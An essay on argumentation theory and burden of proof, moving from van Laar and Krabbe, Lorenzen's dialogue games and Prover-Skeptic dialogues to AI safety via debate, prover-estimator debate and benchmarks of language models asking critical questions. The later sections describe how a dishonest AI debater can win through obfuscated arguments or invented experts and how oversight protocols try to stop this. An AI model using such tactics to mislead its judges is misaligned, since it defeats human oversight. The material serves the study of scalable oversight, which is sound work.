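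In both columns, the critic does not have to argue for the opposite, because doubting even a presumption is not the same as denying it. Bruce would also gain little by making Wilma argue that there is phosphorus in the tube, since the failure of her argument would not show that he could defend his own.

Rescorla, who thinks that speakers must defend any assertion that someone challenges, comes close to these rules. In a passage that van Laar and Krabbe quote, he says that someone who challenges the statement "I have a physical body" must explain their position, to help the speaker find premises that both can accept, but does not have to prove the opposite. Van Laar and Krabbe would also require the challenger to show that the challenge is appropriate. This requirement offers a better way to deal with the stranger at the cocktail party who demanded proof that Rescorla's name was Michael. People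 at parties normally accept the names they hear, so Rescorla could have asked why the man doubted his name and why he was raising the matter there. If the man had seen another name on Rescorla's invitation, he would have had a good answer.

The rules also slightly limit Bea's endless questions about the weather forecast. Abe can ask her at any point why she doubts his latest reason. She may decline to answer as long as she is questioning things she never accepted. But if she questions something that people take for granted in ordinary conversation, such as whether Abe can remember what he watched last night, she has to explain her doubt.

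Wording also matters, because a short question like "Why not?" could be a request for an explanation or for a counterargument. The philosopher David Miller, a follower of Karl Popper, says that when someone asks him why he thinks a hypothesis is true, he answers "Why not?" This sounds like a demand that the questioner prove the hypothesis false, which the table forbids if the questioner has only expressed doubt. But Miller explains that he is inviting the questioner to name a disadvantage of the hypothesis, which van Laar and Krabbe allow.

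Critics can be unclear in the same way. Van Laar (2013), in *Criticism in need of clarification*, gives the example of "Why? Says who?" The proponent cannot tell whether this critic would accept the word of an expert, a witness or the general public. Macagno (2013), in a commentary on that paper, points out that a vague challenge seldom obliges the critic to explain anything, but also lets the proponent answer in almost any way he likes. A more specific challenge can narrow his options, but the critic may then have to show that it is reasonable.

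In Macagno's example, the proponent cites an expert called Erwin. The critic may ask whether Erwin is biased or knows the subject, and the proponent has to answer. If the critic instead asks why anybody should believe an expert, she is challenging a presumption of the discussion and must give her own reasons first. Her position is especially weak if she asked for an expert opinion herself, because by asking she accepted that such opinions count.

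### Fallacies on both sides

Even a critic's first criticism can be a mistake. She commits the *straw man* fallacy if she attacks something that the proponent did not say, or did not say in that way. She can also go wrong by challenging a fixed concession, or by doubting a conclusion while still accepting everything that supports it. Suppose Wilma accepts Bruce's whole argument that there is no living organism in the tube because there is no phosphorus in it. If she later asks why there is no living organism, she must take back either the claim about phosphorus or the step from it to the conclusion.

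The critic's other fallacies are failures to answer when she must. If she rejects a claim and won't argue against it, or challenges a presumption and won't justify the challenge, she evades a burden of proof. If she challenges a presumption and won't even explain her doubt, she commits what van Laar and Krabbe call the fallacy of *thwarting*, because she has removed an agreed starting point without telling the proponent what her position now is. They compare her to the peevish answerer in Aristotle's *Topics*, who refuses to grant what he should.

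The proponent's main temptation is to shift the burden of proof to a critic who has only expressed doubt. He commits a closely related fallacy if he asks her to justify challenging a statement that was never a presumption. He can also gain by pretending that she has challenged a fixed concession, because he may leave the discussion without losing it if she goes back on something they had agreed to keep.

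Several of these have close parallels in AI checking. The stated conditions of a logic puzzle are fixed concessions, and a critic model that disputes them has stopped checking the solution. A critic that paraphrases a step inaccurately and then refutes the paraphrase commits the straw man fallacy. The earlier prompt that makes the critic quote the faulty sentence word for word helps here, because anyone can compare the quotation with the trace. The rules about answering are harder to apply when a critic model returns a single report on a finished answer. Nobody questions it afterwards, so it can meet its burden of criticism only by explaining its objections in that report.

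### Whether a critic should help the proponent

Van Laar and Krabbe conclude that a discussion needs the competition between proponent and critic, whose aims are opposed, but that cooperation should soften it. In their view, a critic with counterconsiderations should disclose them on request, even though this helps the proponent answer her. In a commentary published with the paper, the philosopher Marcelo Dascal welcomes the attention to cooperation but doubts that it can be a duty for critics in general. He tests the idea against people who argue to win, the charitable critic he finds in Leibniz, and the hostile one he finds in Popper.

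In what Dascal calls a *dispute*, each party wants to defeat an adversary, so giving the adversary useful advice would be self-defeating. Dascal is right about this, and van Laar and Krabbe's thesis has to be limited to discussions in which the parties want to resolve their disagreement on its merits. But he makes the critic's duty sound stricter than it is. Under their rules, she has to explain her doubt only if she has challenged a presumption, and in other cases she merely does better to explain it. An audience may also need the explanation even when the critic would rather keep it to herself. If Wilma says nothing about arsenic, she may well win the argument, but a judge would never learn whether Bruce could have ruled arsenic out.

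Leibniz appears to ask more of critics than van Laar and Krabbe do. In April 1695 his friend Placcius had sent him a recent work and asked for criticism. Leibniz replied that long experience had taught him not to disdain anything easily, and that he read other people's writings for what might improve him, not for their failures. Dascal infers that a critic's first task is to find what is valuable in a position and to ask questions that bring out the thinking behind it. Van Laar and Krabbe mention such help only in passing, as when a critic asks "Is it because of S?" and so suggests a reason for the claim.

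But Leibniz was turning Placcius down. He wrote that criticism takes more work and that Placcius should not expect it from him. The letter therefore describes a generous reader better than it describes a critic. Such generosity can help a critic avoid false alarms, because she will understand a step before objecting to it, but a reader who looks mainly for what is valuable is also likely to miss errors.

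For Popper, criticising a theory means pointing out a contradiction, either within it or between it and something else. If a theory leads to a false conclusion, rational people must abandon it. Dascal thinks this leaves no room for helpful hints that might save the theory, so a cooperative burden would be self-defeating here too. This is the least convincing of his three cases. A refutation gives the proponent a great deal of guidance, whether or not the critic means to help. If Wilma takes a living microbe out of the tube and puts it under a microscope, Bruce knows exactly what he has to explain away, and everybody else can look too. Van Laar and Krabbe ask the critic to disclose her reasons, which a hostile critic can do as fully as a friendly one.

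Dascal himself proposes that we stop treating cooperation and competition as opposites. In his view, most debates do not require choosing between a claim and its denial, and a critic's hints can lead the proponent to a modified position that neither party held at the start. Bruce, for example, might end up saying that the tube contains no organism of any known kind. Dascal compares this to the way mediators and psychotherapists get people to reframe a conflict. The approach suits debates about policy or the merits of a theory. It is less useful for checking whether step four of a proof follows from step three, though a critic's hints may still help repair the proof.

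Later writers also think that whether arguers should cooperate depends on the circumstances. Stevens and Cohen (2018), in *The attraction of the ideal has no traction on the real*, hold that the roles of proponent and opponent help people think but hinder cooperation, and that arguers can choose more cooperative roles. Dutilh Novaes, in *Who's afraid of adversariality?*, rejects both the view that argument should never be adversarial and the view that it always should be.

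Van Laar and Krabbe argue from the purpose of a discussion and report no experiments on whether disclosure improves the outcome. In Bruce's case it probably would, because a test for arsenic could show that he is wrong. But they treat "What makes you doubt T?" and "What would convince you of T?" as the same request, though the answers can be very different. In Plato's *Euthydemus*, Dionysodorus says that he and Euthydemus know everything. Ctesippus tells them what would convince him. If each can say how many teeth the other has, and a count proves them right, he will trust them about everything else. They could have met this demand without knowing everything, by looking in each other's mouths beforehand.

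## Prover and sceptic: when questioning guarantees a correct result

Ctesippus's question about teeth was a poor test, because someone who did not know everything could still pass it. Around 1960 the German logicians Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz devised a dialogue in which the critic's questions are a reliable test. If she chooses them well, the proponent can win only if his claim is *logically valid*, meaning that it holds whatever the facts are. For example, "if it is raining and cold, then it is raining" is valid, but "it is raining" is not.

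### Lorenzen and Lorenz's game

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives the rules. The proponent opens by stating a claim, and the critic, whom Lorenzen and Lorenz call the opponent, attacks it. Every later move has to attack or defend an earlier statement, and the main logical word in that statement determines how:

| One player states | The other attacks by | The first defends by |
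|---|---|---|
| A and B | asking for either half | stating that half |
| if A, then B | stating A | stating B |

When the defender asserts an "and" statement, the attacker chooses which half to ask for, because anyone who asserts both halves should be ready to defend either. When the statement is an "or", the defender chooses which half to defend, because he has claimed only that at least one is true. The attacker challenges an "if-then" statement by granting the first half and asking the defender to establish the second.

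These rules apply to both players, but one more applies only to the proponent. He may make an *atomic* statement (one without logical words, such as "it is cold") only if the critic has already made it, so he can't bring in facts of his own. Hamblin thought a similar rule unnecessarily strong for ordinary discussion, but here the guarantee depends on it. A player with no legal move left loses. The players also agree at the start on a limit for repeating attacks, which is one in the simplest games, so that every game is finite.

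Suppose the proponent says that if it is raining and cold, then it is raining ("if A and B, then A"). The game goes like this:

1. The critic attacks by stating the first half, that it is raining and cold.
2. The proponent would like to answer that it is raining, but the critic has not yet made that atomic statement. So he attacks her "and" statement and asks for its first half.
3. She has to state that it is raining.
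4. He now states it too, which completes his defence. She has nothing left to attack, and he wins.

Now suppose he says that if it is raining, then it is raining and cold ("if A, then A and B"):

1. The critic states that it is raining.
2. The proponent can't attack an atomic statement, so he defends his claim by stating that it is raining and cold.
3. She asks for the second half.
4. He would have to state that it is cold, but she has never said so. He has no legal move, and she wins.

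At step 3 she could have asked for the first half instead. He would have answered that it is raining, which she had already granted, and won with an invalid claim. Winning a single game is therefore weak evidence that a claim is valid. Lorenzen and Lorenz call a claim valid only if the proponent has a *winning strategy*, a plan that works whatever the critic does. He has one in the first game, where the critic never had a choice, but not in the second. Logicians have since proved that the claims with a winning strategy are exactly those that are valid in standard logic.

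This correspondence depends on the rules of procedure as well as on the rules for each logical word. Suppose the proponent claims "it is raining or it is not raining". The critic asks which, and he has to answer that it is not raining, because he can't be the first to make an atomic statement. She attacks by stating that it is raining. He could now repeat her statement as his answer to the first question, but Lorenzen and Lorenz's stricter rules require him to deal with her latest attack first, and there is no defence against an attack on "not". He loses, as he should in *intuitionistic* logic, which does not accept "A or not A" as a general law. If the rules let him go back and change his first answer, he wins, and the result is classical logic.

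Bea could not keep Abe talking for ever in this game, because she could not attack atomic statements and would run out of other statements to attack. The game establishes only what follows from the facts the critic supplies, so Abe and Bea could not use it to find out whether it will rain tomorrow.

### Dutilh Novaes's Prover and Skeptic

The game can also help explain why people write proofs the way they do. In *A precis of the dialogical account of deduction*, Dutilh Novaes describes a proof as a specialised conversation between a Prover, who wants to establish a conclusion, and a Skeptic, who wants to block it, though not at all costs. The Skeptic starts the conversation by granting some premises, and can then offer a counterexample to a step or ask for clarification if the Prover goes too fast. Each of these moves accounts for one feature of deduction.

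The threat of counterexamples explains *necessary truth-preservation*, the requirement that the conclusion of each step must be true if its premises are. If all dogs are animals and Fido is a dog, then Fido must be an animal. A step that is only very likely to be right leaves room for an exception, which a determined Skeptic will look for. If no step has an exception, the proof is a winning strategy for the Prover.

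Proofs proceed in small steps because the sceptic can ask for clarification. Dutilh Novaes, in *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction*, imagines someone who states the axioms of arithmetic and then concludes Fermat's last theorem in a single step. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so nobody will find a counterexample, but the one-step argument would not convince anyone who doubted the theorem. How small the steps must be depends on the audience, and students need more of them than readers of a mathematics journal.

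Deduction requires people to set aside their beliefs because they have to reason from premises they have merely granted. Anyone who grants that every cow is blue, and that everything blue consists of stone, has to conclude that every cow consists of stone. Dutilh Novaes, who gives this example, expects most high-school students to be indignant at the idea that this is a good deduction. In the 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria told unschooled peasants in Uzbekistan that all bears in the Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. When he asked what colour the bears there are, one man replied that he couldn't say because he had never seen them. In a debate, by contrast, people often grant a premise just to see where it leads. According to a review by Stovall, in *Deduction as a dialogical device*, Dutilh Novaes thinks this practice also helps people take up each other's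 perspectives.

People who know some logic still tend to rate an argument as valid when they believe its conclusion. A critic model could make the same mistake when a right answer rests on bad reasoning. This is a good reason to withhold the correct answer from the critic, as Chang and Geng do in *RAudit*.

The Prover and the Skeptic have opposite aims, but they also cooperate. A Prover who cared only about winning would take the largest steps possible, since a valid leap is as safe from counterexamples as a series of small steps. Dutilh Novaes argues that competition alone can't explain why a proof must be clear, and that the two must also share the aim of finding out what follows from the premises and why. She compares them to the prosecution and the defence in a trial, who oppose each other in a procedure meant to produce justice.

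Most proofs are monologues, which is an obvious objection to treating proof as a dialogue. Dutilh Novaes replies that mathematicians have "silenced" the Skeptic by doing the job themselves. They look for counterexamples to their own steps and add detail where a reader might get lost. French's *Prover-Skeptic Games and Logical Pluralism* shows how this is possible in a simple case. Two students, Penelope and Scott, argue about a chain of "if-then" statements. In everyday terms, Penelope says that if rain cancels the match, and a cancelled match fills the pub, then rain fills the pub. Scott grants both premises, supposes that it is raining, and asks how she gets to a full pub. She says she can get there if he grants that the match is off. He asks why he should. She answers that rain cancels the match, so she needs only the rain. He asks why he should grant that it is raining, and she points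 out that he has already supposed it.

French proves that in this logic the sceptic can challenge any given claim in essentially only one way. Scott's part therefore takes no creativity, and Penelope could play it herself by picking at random which claim to challenge. Scott only asks for more proof until there is none left to ask for, and never has to find a counterexample. But a critic without time to check the whole proof has to decide where to look, which can be much harder.

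### A dispute with Lorenzen's followers

Dutilh Novaes (2020) borrows the idea of a winning strategy from Lorenzen's tradition, but argues in *The Prover–Skeptic Dialogues* that his dialogical logic, despite its valuable insights, fails as a philosophical account of deduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she regards the original games as adversarial, with no room for cooperation. She and French also object that the games are too formal to be real dialogues, because they deal only with logical words and not with what the atomic statements are about.

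The logician Wilfrid Hodges had already observed that some attacks in these games help the other side. In the game about rain and cold, for example, the critic's attack led directly to the statement the proponent needed. Rahman (2022), in *Dialogical Insights on Structural Rules*, rewrites the argument between Penelope and Scott in Lorenzen's style and finds that it stays closer to their everyday conversation than the Prover-Skeptic version does, and is no more adversarial. He also objects that the Prover-Skeptic games take their rules for "if" from an existing proof system and add a conversational reading, whereas Lorenzen and Lorenz explain the meaning of "if" by how people attack and defend it.

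The charge of formality was fair to the standard games, but Rahman and others have since developed versions in which the critic can ask the proponent to justify an atomic statement. A proponent who says that the philosopher Bachir Diagne is from Senegal, for example, might offer Diagne's passport as evidence. Rahman's reply about cooperation is convincing too, since Lorenzen's rules make the proponent break a claim down just as Scott's questions do. But these rules are the same for every critic, so they don't explain why a proof that satisfies an expert may need more steps for a student. Both sides accept that a winning strategy amounts to a proof.

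### What a second player adds

The players in the games described so far need only enough skill to follow the rules. Computer scientists have also studied games in which a judge with little time gets help from players who are much more capable but may be dishonest.

With a single prover, the judge can rely only on evidence she can check. This is enough for many hard problems. Filling in a very large sudoku can take a huge amount of work, but once the prover shows her a completed grid, she can quickly check whether it obeys the rules. Questions whose "yes" answers have evidence of this kind form a class called *NP*. "Quickly" means that the work of checking grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

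If the prover says that a sudoku has no solution, there may be no short proof, and a list of every failed attempt would be far too long to read. A second player with the opposite aim can help. If there were a solution, she would produce it and the judge would check it, so if she produces nothing, the judge can conclude that no solution exists. This argument from ignorance is sound only if the second player would certainly have found a solution had one existed.

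Two players can also settle questions about long sequences of choices. Suppose the prover claims that White can force a win in a board game where each side makes twenty moves and has ten options for each. Black can play 10<sup>20</sup> different sequences of moves, and a written strategy would need a reply to all of them. But if one debater plays White, the other plays Black, and neither makes mistakes, the judge needs only to see who wins one game. The prover's claim means that *some* first move exists such that for *every* reply there is *some* second move, and so on. In Lorenzen and Lorenz's rules, likewise, the defender picks the example for a "some" statement, and the attacker picks the case for an "every" statement.

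In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems this way, with two models arguing before a human judge. They showed that perfect debaters and a judge with limited time can settle every question in *PSPACE*, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only reads a single prover's evidence can settle only questions in NP, and complexity theorists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger. The single prover does less well partly because the judge cannot ask questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a judge who can put random questions to one prover can also settle everything in PSPACE, but his method turns the original problem into algebra, which is seldom possible with questions of human judgement.

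*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a debate might go. One model writes a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model goes through the function line by line to show that the value is right. The reviewer then points to one line that uses a library of ready-made code and claims that the library does not work as the first model assumes. The first model cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number in a moment, without reading the program.

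This works only if the judge gets the last step right and both debaters play as well as possible. Because the judge sees only one of a vast number of lines of argument, one bad choice by the reviewer can lose the debate, just as the critic loses to an invalid claim if she asks for the wrong half of "raining and cold". The 2018 proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and no real model plays perfectly. Still, experimenters have found some signs that debate between language models helps a judge.

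### When nobody can find the flaw

An honest critic with limited computing power may be unable to refute a false claim, even when it can tell that the claim is almost certainly false. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes, and a dishonest prover says that the number itself is prime. Both debaters can run the Miller-Rabin test, which quickly shows that the number is almost certainly not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The critic picks a range to dispute, the prover divides it into ten smaller ones, and so on. Each round fixes about one more digit of the smaller factor, so the critic would have to pick the right range about 300 times in a row. To do better than guess, it would have to factor the number, which is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty.

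In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the argument contains a false step, but neither can find it, so the critic loses the debate even though it is right. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that it arose unplanned in experiments, and conclude that debaters are likely to end up arguing this way in some settings.

Critic models can have the same difficulty outside a debate. A critic that has to name the first faulty paragraph can't reply accurately if it has good evidence against the answer but can't tell where the reasoning went wrong.

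In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem by making the prover write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. The critic then doesn't need to explore one branch at a time, and an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of work. But in the programming example, the first model would have to document every piece of code so thoroughly that it had already answered every plausible objection, and debate was attractive mainly because nobody had to do this.

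### Prover-estimator debate

In their newer proposal, Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer require the critic to find the flaw. The critic becomes an *estimator*, which only has to state how likely each claim is:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The prover gets a starting reward, which is larger on average the more this probability favours its answer.
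2. The prover divides its argument into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

The prover gains points if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points if it is wrong. The number of points depends on the size of the error. In the last round, the human's judgement settles what the probability should have been. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with its probabilities for the subclaims that support it.

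Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold, and one is false but nobody can tell which. The estimator can report that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a 90 per cent probability of being true and the argument as a whole a probability of zero. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low, it will gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing. It would do no better by saying that 90 per cent is too high.

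Prover-estimator debate moves the burden of proof from the critic to the prover. In the earlier kind of debate, a claim stood until the critic found the flaw. Now the estimator wins if neither side can find a flaw, so the prover has to show that the estimator's doubt is mistaken.

However, the estimator can also defeat some good arguments. If all ten subclaims are true and the prover knows it, a dishonest estimator can still assign each a probability of 90 per cent and reject the argument as a whole. In this case, an honest prover gains 0.1 every time instead of nothing on average, but this advantage shrinks with every further round.

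The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires *stability*, which means that small errors about the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. The number ρ (rho) measures this. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of error, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ times ε. For example, suppose the claim is that most of 120 studies find that a drug works, and 80 of them do. An estimator would have to reject 20 of the 80 to remove the majority. If it picks the 20 at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of being rejected, but the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. In a proof with a hundred essential steps, rejecting one step at random is enough to overturn the conclusion. Each step then has only a one per cent chance of being rejected, so ρ is 100.

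A lower ρ makes training far more practical. Suppose each claim rests on three true subclaims and the debate lasts ten rounds. If all three are essential at every stage, ρ is 3, and the debaters may need roughly 3<sup>10</sup> (about 59,000) debates before training can distinguish honest provers from dishonest ones. If any two of the three are enough, ρ is 1.5 and they may need only about 58.

An honest estimator doesn't need the argument to be stable. An estimator with somewhat more computing power can keep a dishonest prover's average reward close to what the prover earns by giving right answers, whatever argument the prover uses. So if a question has no stable argument, the method errs towards rejecting a true answer. This is the safer mistake when the aim is to avoid rewarding falsehoods, but users could lose many correct answers.

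Several other assumptions matter too:

- A complete argument that humans could check must exist for the right answer, whether it is yes or no, even if it is far too long to read. The theorem does not extend to everything in PSPACE.
- An honest prover must know the answer to every subclaim it might have to defend.
- The prover can offer only a few subclaims at a time, because the estimator has to consider every combination of true and false. One factor in the bound on its work is 512 for three subclaims but more than a billion for ten.
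- The human must judge the final claims correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems still to solve.

The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof builds one by a procedure that requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find one another way. The results hold on average over many questions, so the judge can still get some individual debates wrong even when training rewards honest answers overall.

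The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how the paper defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

Mathematical proofs often fail the stability condition, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that debaters might write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and reserve prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, such as the claim that a drug works.

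## Critical questions: auditing an argument by its form

A critic who can't check a whole argument can use its form to help decide where to look, because arguments of the same kind tend to go wrong in the same ways. Suppose a hiker sees tracks on a path and concludes that a bear has passed. Reed and Walton (2002), in *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions*, class this as an argument from sign. It is a reasonable argument, but a critic might ask whether the tracks could have another explanation, such as a prankster.

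Walton and others have catalogued dozens of these patterns, which they call *argumentation schemes*. A scheme sets out the premises and conclusion of a common kind of argument that usually supports its conclusion but allows exceptions. Each comes with *critical questions* about the usual exceptions and weak points.

### Argument from expert opinion

The scheme that theorists discuss most often has two premises. One is that a certain person is an expert in some subject, and the other is that this person says a claim in that subject is true. The conclusion is that the claim is true. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, give an everyday example: Dr Smith says that sunscreen is not necessary in May, so you don't need it today. Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, list six critical questions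 for this scheme, which a critic could put as follows:

| Critical question | Applied to Dr Smith |
|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is Dr Smith as an expert? |
| Field | Is Dr Smith an expert on skin care? |
| Opinion | What exactly did Dr Smith say? |
| Trustworthiness | Is Dr Smith honest, careful and unbiased? |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree? |
| Backup evidence | What evidence does Dr Smith have? |

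Reed and Walton apply the questions to two bad arguments from a logic textbook. In one, a family physician called Dr Bradshaw says that certain exotic atoms hold the key to nuclear fusion at room temperature, and the arguer believes him because he is an expert physician. The field question exposes the mistake. In the other, the chairman of the R. J. Reynolds tobacco company has told Congress that smoking is not addictive. He may well know a lot about tobacco, but his company stood to lose from any other answer, so the trustworthiness question is the relevant one.

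Godden and Walton trace critical questions to a general test for good arguments: the premises must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient reason to believe it. The field question tests whether a premise is acceptable. The consistency question tests whether the premises are sufficient, since they may not be if most experts disagree with Dr Smith. But the list covers only typical faults. It doesn't cover, for example, whether you are about to spend the day on a glacier, so an argument can survive all six questions and still be bad.

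Other argument schemes call for different questions. If someone argues for an action on the grounds that it would achieve a goal, a critic should ask whether there are better ways to achieve the goal, whether the action is possible, what side effects it would have, and whether it conflicts with other goals. A critic that mistakes one kind of argument for another will ask the wrong questions.

### Whether asking is enough

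Walton originally held that an appropriate critical question defeats an argument for the moment. The burden of proof returns to the proponent, and the argument regains its force only when he answers the question satisfactorily. The philosopher Robert Pinto objected that asking a question isn't enough to defeat an argument. He thought critical questions show a critic where to look for evidence against the argument, and the critic has to find that evidence. For example, if a critic asks whether there are other ways to achieve a goal, the proponent can reply that he can't think of any, and ask whether the critic can.

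Walton, Reed and Henry Prakken proposed a compromise, which Godden and Walton develop. The critic can question the proponent's assumptions without offering evidence, but must support any allegation that a question carries. Gordon and Walton built a similar distinction into Carneades, a computer model of argument with three kinds of premise. An ordinary premise needs support from the start, a presumption stands until somebody questions it, and an exception counts only if the critic can support it. In *Shifting the Burden of Proof in Witness Testimony*, Walton (2014) also treats the problem as one of sorting critical questions into assumptions and exceptions. In the sunscreen example, the proponent should be able to quote Dr Smith, but a critic who suggests that Dr Smith is dishonest should have some reason.

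Sorting the questions doesn't always work. When Godden and Walton tried it on arguments from goals to actions, every question matched a premise that the proponent had already stated, so none seemed to need support from the critic. They concluded that the critic's burden depends on how she asks. "Are there alternatives?" may be a simple enquiry, which needs only a brief answer, or it may imply that the proponent has overlooked one, in which case she should say which. Either way, once the proponent has answered, she has to show that the answer is inadequate. Van Laar and Krabbe's counterconsiderations let a critic do more than ask, since she can name a possible alternative without having to prove that it is better.

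Neither extreme would suit critic models. A model can ask all six questions about every expert that another model cites, with almost no effort, so if asking were enough to defeat an appeal to an expert, every such appeal would fail. But if only contrary evidence counted, a model that had invented its expert could simply reply that the expert was real. Godden and Walton's rule is too lenient here, because the critic may be unable to show that this reply is false. It would be better to require the proponent to identify the source.

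Walton (2003), in *Is there a Burden of Questioning?*, asks whether someone who lets an argument pass without questioning it has conceded it. He starts from court cases in which juries ruled against an expert's testimony that nobody had challenged. Godden and Walton answer that it depends on the rules of the discussion. Jurors may draw their own conclusions from the evidence, so they don't have to accept an argument just because the other side's lawyer ignored it. What a critic model's silence shows depends on its instructions. If the model has to list every error it finds, its silence about a step suggests that it found nothing wrong there, but if it has to report only the first error, its silence about later steps doesn't show whether it found errors in them.

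Questioning can also go on too long. The trustworthiness question alone includes asking whether the expert is biased, honest and conscientious, and each answer can prompt further questions. According to Godden and Walton, a line of questioning ends when one side fails to meet its burden of proof, and the result holds only for the information available so far.

### How well models ask critical questions

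Calvo Figueras and Agerri collected 220 real passages of argument on subjects such as politics and airline policy, with about 22 critical questions for each. Some of the questions came from Walton's templates and the rest from the language model Llama 3 70B. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled 61 per cent of the questions useful, meaning that the answer could challenge an argument in the passage. They labelled 23 per cent unhelpful, meaning valid but unlikely to lead to such a challenge, and 16 per cent invalid, for example because they were off the subject or so general that they would fit any text. These figures cover both sources, so they do not measure the model alone.

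Calvo Figueras and Agerri then had eleven models write three questions for each of 34 test passages, and scored each model by the share of its questions that were useful. They concluded that the models had substantial room for improvement. But the models dated from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so this is weak evidence about today's much stronger ones. In earlier work, they found that models often asked vague questions, brought in ideas that were not in the text, reasoned badly, or merely tested reading comprehension. They also found that models and templates tended to pick out different weaknesses, which is a good reason to use both.

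Calvo Figueras and Agerri's most important result is that the models they tested could not be relied on to decide on their own whether another model's questions were any good. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The human annotators reached only moderate agreement with each other, at 0.54. When models had to label new questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, none scored above 0.1 against human judgement. Models did much better when they only had to match a new question with one that humans had already labelled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reached 0.57, although about 35 per cent of the new questions had no match.

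### Making models defend their verdicts

Critical questions can also test the proponent. Daan Henselmans, Derck Prinzhorn and Arno Libert did this in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, using 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly preferred answer. An answer key would be no use here, so they scored how well each model could defend whatever verdict it reached. Their protocol has four phases:

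1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning that came before it from the justification that the model then gives the user, and put each through the remaining phases.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in the text. It chooses from 13 that suit moral arguments or, if none fits, from about 45 others. It then rewrites the scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
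3. The original model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately score these answers. They check whether the claims are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion. They score each answer and then the defence as a whole.

Suppose a model generates the argument that a nurse should report a colleague's mistake because patients' safety matters more than loyalty. This is *value-based practical reasoning*, which recommends an action because it serves a goal and the values behind it. The critical questions might be whether the nurse could protect patients another way and how reporting would affect her colleague.

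Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would give 7,200 sets of scores. The researchers lost 400 because OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, and another 22 to refusals and technical errors, which left 6,778. The results were as follows:

| Model | Average score (0 to 1) | Defences that failed at least one criterion | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | not available |
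| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Mistral Large | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

The models almost always gave relevant answers, and most of their claims were acceptable. When they failed, it was nearly always because their reasons did not sufficiently support the conclusion. Poor defences were about as long as good ones but used more words like "might" and "perhaps", roughly 13 per thousand words compared with 9. The models contradicted themselves outright in only 2.1 per cent of the scored defences. More often, they stated a verdict firmly and then qualified it under questioning.

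Claude and Llama account for about two-thirds of all failures. Llama's rate is partly due to a technical fault. The model often did not follow the format that separated its reasoning from its answer, so the judges scored the two mixed together. Claude's rate is harder to interpret. Its average score is close to Qwen's, which hardly ever failed, and its defences used phrases such as "I think" or "unclear" about twice as often as the other models' did.

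Some of these qualifications may have been justified. If answering a critical question reveals that the nurse could speak to her colleague first, the model should qualify its verdict. But a model that is avoiding a position might give the same answer, and the scoring penalises both. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They searched the defences for explicit concessions such as "you're right", but 96.7 per cent contained none, so the search didn't resolve it. They suggest giving models a role in a specific situation, where someone affected by the decision can accept or reject a concession. Until someone does this, Claude's failure rate is poor evidence that it reasons worse about ethics than Qwen.

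The two judges agreed 89.6 per cent of the time, and humans settled the remaining 352 cases. This figure covers only whether a defence failed at least one criterion. Since 18 per cent of the scores included a failure, two judges who failed defences at random at that rate would agree about 70 per cent of the time. Claude and Llama had the most failures, and the judges disagreed about 29 per cent of Claude's defences and 30 per cent of Llama's. They never disagreed about Qwen's.

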